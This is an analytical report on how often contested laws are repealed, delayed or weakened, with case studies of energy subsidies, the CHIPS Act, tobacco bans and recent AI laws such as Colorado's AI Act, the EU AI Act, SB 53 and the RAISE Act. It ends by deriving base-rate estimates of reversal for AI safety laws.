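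### Did the beneficiaries fail to protect the credits?

The law's designers had expected local jobs to protect it. Republican-controlled districts were due to receive 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs, according to *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But all 14 of the letter's signers who were still in the House voted for the House version of the budget bill, according to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*. That bill passed by one vote, so any one of them could have stopped it.

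There are two competing explanations for this. Inside Climate News' *What Does the 'Big Beautiful' Debate Tell Us* argues that most of the workers who might have defended the credits did not have their jobs yet. A Honda battery plant in Ohio, for example, had hired about 450 of a planned 2,200 people. Social Europe's *When Ideology Trumps Economic Interests* argues instead that party loyalty outweighs local interests however long a law has been in force, and it dismisses the shortage of time as an excuse. Bharat Ramamurti, who helped run Joe Biden's industrial policy, told The Spokesman-Review that he had probably underestimated how far ideology now outweighs the well-being of constituents and local businesses.

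Surveys suggest that people may not credit a law's backers for local projects, a further problem that more time might not have solved. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley surveyed more than 5,000 people in 2024, as DeSmith describes in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*. People who lived near a clean energy project were more likely to know about it, but no more likely to credit Biden. Overall, 49% of respondents thought their governor was at least partly responsible for such projects, and 41% gave Biden some credit. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared counties that received investment with similar ones that did not, and found no consistent reward or punishment for the law in the 2024 elections. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* adds that few of the workers who benefited were mobilized to defend the programs.

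Beneficiaries still seem to have made some difference. The House bill would have nearly eliminated the energy credits, and the final law was milder. Phenomenal World (2025) argued during the negotiations that corporate investment had created a group of Republicans large enough to influence the outcome.

The pattern of cuts also shows which beneficiaries had influence. Nuclear plants, carbon capture and biofuels, which have long had Republican allies, kept their credits or gained more generous ones. Wind and solar companies are organized too, but they lost most of their future credits. Car buyers lost their credits entirely. Nearly 490,000 people claimed the credit for a new electric car in 2023, but people who have already bought a car have little reason to defend the credit for later buyers.

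Congress ended the subsidy for new wind and solar projects but protected investments that companies had already made. Projects that had started construction before 2025 kept their credits, and later projects could still qualify if they started construction before July 5, 2026, or began producing electricity before 2028. Sunk investment may therefore protect investors even if it doesn't prevent a law's repeal.

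Local interests have more influence when a vote matters less to the party. In 2023, the House voted, with 12 Democrats in support, to oppose Biden's decision to delay new tariffs on solar panels. CSIS reports that each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to support the tariffs. The vote concerned one trade measure and split the solar industry, so members could defend a local factory without risking their party's agenda.

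### Why did chip subsidies do better?

Trump asked Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act in March 2025. Four months later, Congress raised the act's tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no factory award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced by July 2026. The administration renegotiated some awards instead. Intel, for example, gave the government a 9.9% stake in exchange for its funding and no longer had to meet its construction milestones.

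The government has continued to make new awards. According to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the government had funded 49 projects by July 2026 and paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the direct funding it had promised.

The research program fared much worse. The Commerce Department canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided, including the award for a national research center that the law requires. It has since made smaller research awards, such as $389 million for four companies (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). The factory program therefore counts as "intact" and the research program as "weakened or postponed". The research cuts wouldn't appear in a count of repeals because Congress did not have to vote on them.

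The survival of the CHIPS Act's factory subsidies is the strongest evidence here that beneficiaries protect a law. But the CHIPS Act differed from the Inflation Reduction Act in other ways that could explain its survival. Republicans saw chip factories as a way to compete with China. Ending the factory subsidies would also have saved much less money than ending the energy credits. And 17 Republican senators and 24 House Republicans voted for the CHIPS Act, while none voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, although Ragusa describes virtually all Republicans as having voted against both. Two laws are too few to show which difference mattered most.

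Opponents may also get rid of the chip tax credit without repealing it. It covers only factories that start construction by the end of 2026, and its defenders need a new majority in Congress to extend it. On November 19, a Republican senator from Texas and a Democratic senator from Arizona, states with large chip plants, introduced a bill to extend it for five years (Park 2026, iNews24). Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, argues for letting it expire, which he calls the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidizing data centers.

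### Are laws most exposed before they take effect?

A law is probably easiest to repeal before it takes effect. No company has yet paid to comply with it and nobody has received its benefits, so repeal restores a familiar situation. In states with veto referendums, opponents also have to collect their signatures in the first months after enactment.

New Zealand repealed three measures in its tobacco law before any of them took effect. The Labour government passed the law in December 2022. It would have cut the number of shops allowed to sell tobacco from about 6,000 to 600 in 2024, removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes in 2025, and banned tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onward, starting in 2027. Shopkeepers campaigned against the changes with support from tobacco companies. Labour lost the October 2023 election, and the parties that formed the new government agreed to repeal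 all three measures. Parliament did so in February 2024.

The timing made repeal easier. The oldest people covered by the sales ban were 15, so no adult had yet been refused cigarettes because of it. The government could also keep the tax revenue from future sales, which the finance minister said would help pay for tax cuts. But the repeal followed a change of government, and new governments also repeal laws already in force. Australia's Parliament repealed the country's carbon tax two years after it took effect.

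Britain has now passed a similar ban with a much shorter delay. Partridge (2026) reported in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* in April 2026 that the bill had become law. According to the NHS page *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, since updated), sales to anyone born from 2009 onward become illegal on January 1, 2027. New Zealand's ban would have started four years after it passed, which left time for an election. Britain's starts after about eight months, and the next general election isn't due until 2029. If opponents win it, they will probably have to repeal a ban that shops have followed for more than two years.

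There seems to be no systematic study of whether delayed start dates make repeal more likely. The ten parts of the Affordable Care Act allow a rough comparison. Together they spent about 47 part-years on the books before they took effect, and Congress abolished three of them in that time: the long-term care program, the Medicare payment board and the tax on costly employer plans. They spent about 68 part-years in effect, during which Congress abolished or disabled another three. The hazards were

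3 endings ÷ 47 part-years = 0.064, or about 6% a year before taking effect,

3 endings ÷ 68 part-years = 0.044, or about 4% a year afterward.

With three endings in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. The parts that started late also differed from the rest. Congress may have delayed the tax on costly plans because it was already unpopular.

A delay before a law takes effect can protect it for a while, because people may not organize against burdens they haven't felt. Cook County, for example, repealed its drinks tax only after shoppers had started paying it. Ragusa estimates that the risk of repeal in Congress keeps rising for the first ten years, which also doesn't suggest that federal laws are most at risk before they take effect. However, a long delay gives opponents more chances to ask for changes, as they did in Colorado, where legislators postponed the state's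 AI Act before it had taken effect.

Whether a law's costs or benefits arrive first probably matters more to its survival than its start date alone. Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act after its surcharge had started but before most of its drug coverage had. The clean energy credits took effect quickly, but many of the factories they supported were still hiring when Congress cut the credits. In both cases, many of the law's potential defenders had yet to benefit.

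### Which features predict survival?

In the table, evidence is strong if several data sets agree, moderate if it comes mainly from one large data set, and weak if it comes from a few cases.

| Feature | Evidence that it helps a law survive | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The party that passed the law keeps power | Federal agencies, programs and major laws were all more likely to end after political control changed | Strong |
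| The law is more than ten years old | The risk falls with age for agencies, programs and landmark laws, though researchers disagree about why | Strong |
| The majority is divided, or has not been out of power for long | Major repeals since 1877 fit this pattern, but the 2025 energy cuts fit it poorly | Moderate |
| The law gets little attention | Less prominent state policies lasted longer, but most were probably not under attack | Moderate |
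| Its beneficiaries have allies in the ruling party | Chip factories, nuclear plants and biofuels kept their subsidies; wind and solar lost most of theirs | Weak |
| Companies have already invested | Congress spared existing energy projects but cut credits for later ones | Weak |
| Both parties voted for it | The CHIPS Act kept its factory subsidies, but Congress quickly repealed the bipartisan Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act | Weak |
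| It has already taken effect | New Zealand's ban fell before it started, but Australia's carbon tax fell afterward | Weak |

Legislators have little control over the features with the strongest evidence of helping laws survive, such as a law's age and who wins the next election. They can try to give a law defenders, but this may conflict with keeping it out of the news. Beneficiaries will defend a law only if they know it helps them, and telling them also reminds its opponents. Biden said less about the Inflation Reduction Act as time went on, and DeSmith suggests he may have wanted to avoid endangering projects in Republican and closely divided districts. If so, saying less didn't save the law's tax credits, and it probably left fewer people aware of what they would lose.

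## What has happened to AI laws so far?

Legislators began passing broad AI laws only in 2024, so none has a long record. Colorado has replaced its law with a narrower one, the EU has postponed a large part of its AI Act, and a US president has revoked an executive order on AI. The other major measures still stand, although New York softened its law within months of enacting it.

These measures address two problems. Laws on *automated decisions* cover software that helps choose who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, and are mainly meant to prevent discrimination. Laws on *catastrophic risk* cover the most powerful general-purpose systems, called frontier models, which might help someone build a weapon or escape their developer's control. A law on automated decisions can bind thousands of employers, banks and landlords, while a law on catastrophic risk binds a handful of AI companies. The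 records of the two groups so far differ enough to count them separately.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law on automated decisions. The Senate passed the bill by 23 votes to 11 on May 3, 2024. The House passed an amended version by 41 to 22 on May 8, and the Senate accepted it the same day by 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

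The act would have required companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, starting February 1, 2026. It would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if the company followed a list of steps. A business using such a system would have had to run a risk-management program, assess the system's impact, and review it every year. The business would also have had to tell people when AI was helping to decide about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal.

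Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who made his money in internet companies, signed the act on May 17. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reported that he attached a letter saying he signed "with reservations". He warned that the act's "complex compliance regime" could hold back innovation, and he asked legislators to refine it before it took effect. His administration had wanted the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, to settle for a task force. Connecticut's governor had just promised to veto a matching bill, which left Colorado on its own. The Colorado attorney general's office, by contrast, worried that the bill contained too few safeguards.

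The first attempt to rewrite the act failed. On April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended, two of the act's original sponsors introduced a bill to amend it. The bill did not get past a Senate committee, where a motion by Rodriguez passed 5 to 2 on May 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025).

Polis then called a special session for August, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, and put the AI act on its agenda. Legislators could not agree on changes to the act's substance, so they changed only its effective date. The House first favored October 1, 2026, but then voted 48 to 14 for June 30, according to Privacy World's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). At that point the act counted as "weakened or postponed".

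#### The lawsuits and the halt to enforcement

In March 2026 Polis released a new proposal that dropped the bias audits and the detailed plans for reducing risk, and relied mainly on notices to consumers. His office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9, arguing that the act violated its freedom of speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act's ban on discrimination exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, its first court action against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued in its announcement that the act denied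 people equal protection, both through that exemption and by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups. In its complaint, the department said that businesses facing liability would adjust their systems by race and sex to remove such differences, even if no court had found them unlawful.

No judge has ruled on these arguments. The state, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the case because legislators seemed likely to replace the act. On April 27 a magistrate judge agreed and temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the act, which left it "disabled" two months before its duties would have begun. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order.

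Polis's proposal came before the lawsuit. The suit may have added urgency, but it probably didn't create the majority for a rewrite, which had been forming since he signed the act.

#### The replacement

Rodriguez introduced a new bill on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7, the House passed it with amendments 57 to 6 on May 9, and the Senate accepted the amendments 34 to 1 on May 12. Polis signed it on May 14, three days before the old act's second anniversary, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law repeals the 2024 provisions and replaces them with narrower ones. Its duties start on January 1, 2027.

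| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and users of AI | Dropped |
| Run a risk-management program, assess impact, review yearly | Users of AI | Dropped |
| Report discrimination risks or findings to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Publish a summary of high-risk systems | Developers and users of AI | Dropped |
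| Give business customers technical documentation | Developers | Kept |
| Tell people that AI is helping to decide about them | Users of AI | Kept |
| Let people correct wrong data | Users of AI | Kept |
| Offer human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Under the law, people now get more information about decisions and can challenge the results, but companies no longer have to look for discrimination in advance. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before going to court.

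The new law is wider in one respect, because it removed the 2024 act's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). It still seems right to code the 2024 act as "replaced by a weaker law", since its central duty is gone. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also says the bill repeals significant portions of the act.

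As with Canada's federal fuel charge, opponents got the law changed without winning an election. The same governor and Senate sponsor held office throughout, and the sponsor, Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the original act had been "pretty aggressive". The change followed two years of task forces and collapsed deals, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

#### Opposition to the replacement

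Businesses are now asking for more time under the weaker law. The attorney general proposed rules for it on August 11, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026), and issued a revised draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to wait at least twelve months after publishing the final rules before applying them. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise wasn't binding.

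The April court order may give companies extra time, because it also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. The attorney general can't act on violations of the new law that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. xAI must file the request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and had not filed by mid-November. The duties could therefore begin on January 1 with no penalty for violations, which would make the replacement "disabled" for its first weeks or months. xAI's case looks weaker now, because it mainly attacked a duty to prevent discrimination that the new law no longer contains.

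### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. One part of the law regulates "high-risk" systems, including many of the hiring and lending tools that Colorado sought to regulate. Another requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include catastrophic ones.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed changes on November 19, 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, delayed the duties and took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

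| Part of the act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; December 2026 for marking by some existing systems |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
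| High-risk AI in products covered by safety law | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Two new banned practices | Not in the act | December 2026 |

The EU gave companies 16 more months for high-risk uses and 12 for regulated products. It did so partly because of lobbying and partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. A delay caused by late standards is less worrying than one meant to stop the duties altogether. Still, the EU could postpone the rules again before December 2027, and delay can lead to repeal, as it did for the Affordable Care Act's tax on costly health plans.

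The amendment also strengthened parts of the act and removed no duty already in force. Its two new bans cover AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent and AI that creates child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives their start date as December 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement. The transparency duties still applied from August 2, 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

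The AI Act counts as "weakened or postponed" if it is treated as a single law. Classifying each part separately, as with the Affordable Care Act, is more informative. The high-risk part is "weakened or postponed", while the part on general-purpose models is "intact". Under pressure from many of the same companies, the same institutions postponed the rules on automated decisions but did not change the rules on catastrophic risk.

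### Measures on catastrophic risk

#### The 2023 executive order

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training the largest models to notify the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, just under 15 months after Biden signed it.

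The order counts as "abolished" because the reporting duty ended and Trump did not replace it with anything comparable that year. Some of what the order started survived. For example, the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up to test models, continued under a new name. But the case is weak evidence of how long laws last, because executive orders are easy to revoke.

#### California's SB 53

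In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. A year later he signed a much weaker one, SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers also have to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can't punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

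SB 53 is "intact", and some of the pressure on it has been to strengthen it. OpenAI, one of the companies it regulates, asked California to do so in August 2026. A year earlier, before the law passed, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as meeting the state's requirements if they complied with federal or European rules.

Opposition to SB 53 may have been mild because its opponents had already defeated a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and much of it requires what leading companies had already promised to do. If companies support SB 53 because its demands are modest, its survival is weak evidence that a stricter safety law would survive.

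#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fined them up to $10 million for a first violation of the act and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it.

The amendments followed in early 2026 and brought the text close to California's. They cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, dropped the limit on releasing dangerous models, and added a state office to oversee developers. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than in California. The duties start on January 1, 2027.

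The coding depends on which text counts as the enacted law. If it is the version Hochul signed, the law has since been "weakened or postponed". But she and the legislature had agreed on the changes before she signed, so the amended text could equally count as the original law, which would make it "intact". I use the first coding below because it follows the date of enactment, although the amendments don't show that opponents reopened a settled law.

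#### Illinois

Illinois enacted its own frontier law in 2026. It is still intact, but it is too new for that to mean much.

### The drive for federal preemption

Opponents of state AI laws have put much of their effort into persuading the federal government to override them. One act of Congress could override the laws of California, New York and Illinois together, which would be hard to do by campaigning in each state.

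#### Two failures in Congress

Republicans made the first attempt at preemption by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* treats this vote as the best evidence that broad preemption will be hard to pass.

The moratorium would have saved the federal government almost nothing, unlike the same bill's cuts to Medicaid and the clean energy credits, so the bill's supporters had little reason to insist on it. The moratorium also threatened state laws that senators from both parties liked, such as those protecting children online.

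House Republican leaders considered trying again in November 2025 through the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Trump endorsed the idea. Congress passed the defense bill without it.

#### The executive branch

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order told federal agencies to pressure the states. It directed the Justice Department to sue them and threatened to withhold some federal funding. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. Such a statement has limited force, because a judge would still have to agree that federal law takes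 priority.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes another tactic, direct political pressure on Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, which may have stopped bills from passing. As with the drinks industry's deal in California, a count of enacted laws doesn't include this kind of success.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for national AI legislation that again called for preemption. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

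#### From a moratorium to federal safety rules

Later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The draft would still have overridden the state laws on catastrophic risk, because those laws regulate developers.

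Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. Administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Bullock traced a change in their attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. If he is right, the capabilities of new models may be doing more to protect safety laws than the design of the laws is.

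Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require model developers to manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state laws. Late in 2026 the effort moved toward a federal minimum that states could exceed.

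If Congress set a uniform standard, the safety duties in California's, New York's and Illinois's laws could become unenforceable, but companies would still have federal duties. The state laws would then count as "merged", like New Brunswick's carbon tax, rather than undone. If the uniform standard were much weaker than the state laws, the outcome would be closer to "replaced by a weaker law". If Congress set only a minimum standard, the state laws would remain intact.

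None of this has become law. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Counting the outcomes

The table splits the EU act into its two main parts. It also includes California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which the state's privacy agency completed in 2025. These rules start on the same day as Colorado's replacement law, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The replacement law has no separate row because the row for Colorado's 2024 act already records it.

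| Measure | Subject | Enacted | Position in December 2026 | Coded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Catastrophic risk, among others | 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Abolished |
| Colorado's AI Act | Automated decisions | 2024 | Replaced before it took effect | Replaced by a weaker law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automated decisions, among others | 2024 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Weakened or postponed |
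| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Catastrophic risk, among others | 2024 | In force since August 2025 | Intact |
| California's privacy rules | Automated decisions | 2025 | Start in January 2027 | Intact |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Intact |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | 2025 | Amended; starts in January 2027 | Weakened or postponed |
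| Illinois's frontier law | Catastrophic risk | 2026 | Unchanged | Intact |

Two of the eight measures (25%) were undone, meaning abolished or replaced by a weaker law. Two more were weakened or postponed, and four are intact. One of the two undone measures was an executive order, not a law. Without it, one of seven (14%) was undone, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 58%.

None of the four laws on catastrophic risk has been undone, compared with one of the three on automated decisions. The difference may be real, because Colorado's act would have burdened employers, banks and hospitals across the state, while SB 53 applies to a few rich companies, one of which wants it strengthened. But even if the subject made no difference, there was a three in seven (43%) chance that the one law undone would be about automated decisions. The laws on catastrophic risk are also younger on average,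 so opponents have had less time to try to undo them.

The seven laws have spent only about ten law-years on the books between them:

1 replacement ÷ 10 law-years = 0.10, or 10% a year.

The interval around that rate runs from about 0.2% to more than 50% a year, so it is compatible with almost any view of how safe these laws are. All three laws that were replaced, weakened or postponed were changed before the affected duties began. This fits the idea that laws are more vulnerable early on, but hardly any of the other laws have been in force long enough for comparison.

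The list is also short partly because it covers only contested measures. States have passed more than a hundred narrower AI laws, such as those on faked videos of political candidates, and nobody seems to have checked how many of them legislators or courts have since undone. Including them would probably lower the share of AI laws undone, but most never faced the kind of opposition that Colorado's act did.

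## What rate of reversal do these cases suggest for AI safety laws?

A new AI safety law with organized opponents has roughly a one in six chance of being undone within five years, and a one in three chance of being seriously weakened or undone. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 34%. The estimates are based on the counts in earlier sections and a few judgments, which readers can replace with their own.

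Here "undone" means abolished, disabled or replaced by a weaker law. A law is "seriously weakened" if it loses a central duty or most of its penalty, or if legislators postpone its main duties by about a year or more.

### The reference classes

The first four rows of the table cover whole families of laws, whether or not anyone campaigned against them, while the other five cover only laws with known opponents.

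| Reference class | Cases | Undone | Years observed | Yearly rate | Likeness to AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All carbon prices | 100 | 8 | 950 | 0.8% | Fair: industry pays, but many faced no campaign |
| Renewable electricity standards | 31 | 5 | 390 | 1.3% | Good: duties on large companies in many states |
| Sugary drinks taxes | 8 | 1 | 68 | 1.5% | Fair: a concentrated industry, but shoppers see the tax |
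| Limits on facial recognition | About 30 | 2 | About 60 | 3% | Fair: a changing technology, but the laws bind the police |
| Carbon prices with a repeal drive | 10 | 7 | 70 | 10% | Fair: opposed, but the list favors famous cases |
| Renewable standards with a rollback bill | 21 | 5 | 255 | 2% | Good: the same duties, with known opponents |
| Main parts of the Affordable Care Act | 10 | 6 | 115 | 5% | Poor: mostly benefits and taxes |
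| AI laws | 7 | 1 | 10 | 10% | Best, but very young |
| Major US repeal drives | 3 | 1 | 110 | 0.9% | Poor: the most famous national fights |

The years for facial recognition assume that each law had been in force for about two years by the end of 2022. The table leaves out helmet and seat belt laws because they regulate individuals.

The three major repeal drives that Mayhew and Yan identified are probably the cases most people would think of first, but they are almost useless for estimating a rate. Suppose that before looking at them we considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After one success in three, the best estimate is

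(1 success + 1) ÷ (3 cases + 2) = 40%,

with a 95% interval from about 7% to 81%. Adding the quick repeal of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act makes it two successes in four. The estimate rises to 50%, and the interval still runs from about 15% to 85%. The same calculation for the 31 renewable electricity standards gives 18%, with an interval from 7% to 33%. The larger families therefore have to carry the estimate.

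### From the counts to a yearly rate

Adding up the four whole families gives 16 reversals in about 1,470 law-years, or 1.1% a year. That is too low for a law that an industry is already fighting. Among the laws with known opponents, leaving out the three major drives because they overlap with the Affordable Care Act, the rate is

19 reversals ÷ 450 law-years = 0.042, or about 4% a year.

This pooled rate depends most on the renewable electricity standards, which account for more than half of the years. Without them, the rate would be 7% a year. Leaving out any other single class would put it between 3% and 4%.

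The pooled rate is probably too high, because failed campaigns against carbon prices are harder to find than successful ones. If ten more carbon prices had survived repeal drives that nobody cataloged, each with the average of about 9.5 years in force, they would add 95 years and no reversals. The rate would then be

19 reversals ÷ 545 law-years = 0.035, or 3.5% a year.

The number of missing campaigns is a guess, but some correction is better than none, so 3.5% is the central estimate used below.

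#### Laws that fall together

The 95% interval would run from about 2% to 5% a year if all 19 reversals had happened independently, but they did not. Congress repealed three of the Affordable Care Act's taxes in a single law, and two Canadian carbon charges ended on the same day. One group's model bill targeted every renewable electricity standard.

States also copy one another. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) tracked 602 state policies over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictor of which policies a state adopted was its proximity to states that already had them. Since 1990, a state's political leaning has also predicted whether it introduces partisan laws. DellaVigna and Kim didn't study how policies end, but repeals probably spread in some of the same ways.

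Survey statisticians have a standard correction for cases that come in groups. If a group has *m* members and the correlation between their outcomes is *r*, the sample holds only as much information as an independent one smaller by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 14 laws in a family and a correlation of 0.23, the factor is 1 + 13 × 0.23, or about 4. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for repeals, so 0.23 is only an illustration, though it is not extreme for laws with the same opponents. The 19 reversals would then provide about as much information as 5 independent ones. The interval for a count of 5 runs from 1.6 to 11.7, or about a third of the count to 2.3 times it. Multiplying the 3.5% rate by those ratios gives a range of roughly 1% to 8% a year.

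The low end of this range is close to the 1.1% reversal rate found for whole families of laws, including laws that nobody attacked. The high end is a little below the 10% rate for carbon prices that faced a repeal campaign.

#### How many of these laws would be abolished?

Of the 19 reversals, 15 abolished the law, three left it disabled, and one, of Colorado's AI Act, replaced it with a weaker law. The two facial recognition laws that opponents undid were also replaced with weaker ones. Legislators seem to prefer narrowing a technology law to repealing it. Assuming that two-thirds of reversals would be abolitions is a compromise between the pattern across all 19 reversals and the pattern for technology laws.

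#### Serious weakening

Fewer studies recorded cuts and delays, so the estimate for serious weakening rests on less evidence. The years in this table stop at the first cut or delay.

| Reference class | Cases | Cut, postponed or undone | Years before the first change | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU environmental laws marked for cuts | 19 | 16 | About 200 | 8% |
| Main parts of the Affordable Care Act | 10 | 9 | About 73 | 12% |
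| AI laws | 7 | 3 | About 9 | 33% |

Together these classes had 28 changes in about 282 years, or 10% a year. That is probably too high, because some of the EU cuts were small and the sample left out laws whose critics got no reform. US federal programs, most of which had no organized opponents, were restructured or ended at a rate of 4–5% a year in their first decade. For serious weakening of an opposed law, 8% a year seems reasonable. The same correction for laws that fall together gives a range of about 3% to 16%.

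### The estimates

For a law with a 3.5% yearly risk of being undone, the five-year figure is

1 − 0.965^5 = 0.16, or 16%.

| Outcome | Within two years | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolished | 5% (1–10%) | 11% (3–23%) | 20% (6–38%) |
| Undone in any way, including abolished | 7% (2–15%) | 16% (5–34%) | 30% (10–57%) |
| Undone or seriously weakened | 15% (6–29%) | 34% (14–58%) | 57% (26–83%) |

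The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The estimates also simplify by assuming that the risk stays constant over time. Federal laws and agencies were in most danger five to ten years after they began, while the AI laws that have changed so far changed within about two years. If AI laws keep changing this early, the two-year figures are too low.

The gap between the second and third rows is probably the most useful result. Over ten years, an opposed law is more likely than not to be undone or seriously weakened, but it will probably still exist in some form. Its supporters should therefore watch amendments and start dates at least as closely as repeal bills.

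### Adjusting for a particular law

These rates are averages for opposed statutes, and a particular law may be more likely or less likely to be reversed than average. The evidence supports adjusting the numbers for only a few features of a law.

**Legal form.** Federal agencies created by order were about twice as likely to end as those created by statute. If the same held for AI rules, an agency rule or executive order would face about a 7% yearly risk of reversal, compared with 3.5% for a statute. The difference is much larger when the next president has promised to revoke the order, as Trump had with Biden's order on AI.

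A delay before an AI safety law takes effect probably increases the risk that it will be undone, but by an unknown amount. In all three cases where legislators replaced, weakened or postponed an AI statute, they did so before the affected duties began. Parts of the Affordable Care Act ended at a rate of about 6% a year before taking effect and 4% a year afterward. Applying that ratio would raise the two-year chance of being undone from 7% to 10%, but the ratio is based on only three parts that ended before taking effect and three that ended afterward.

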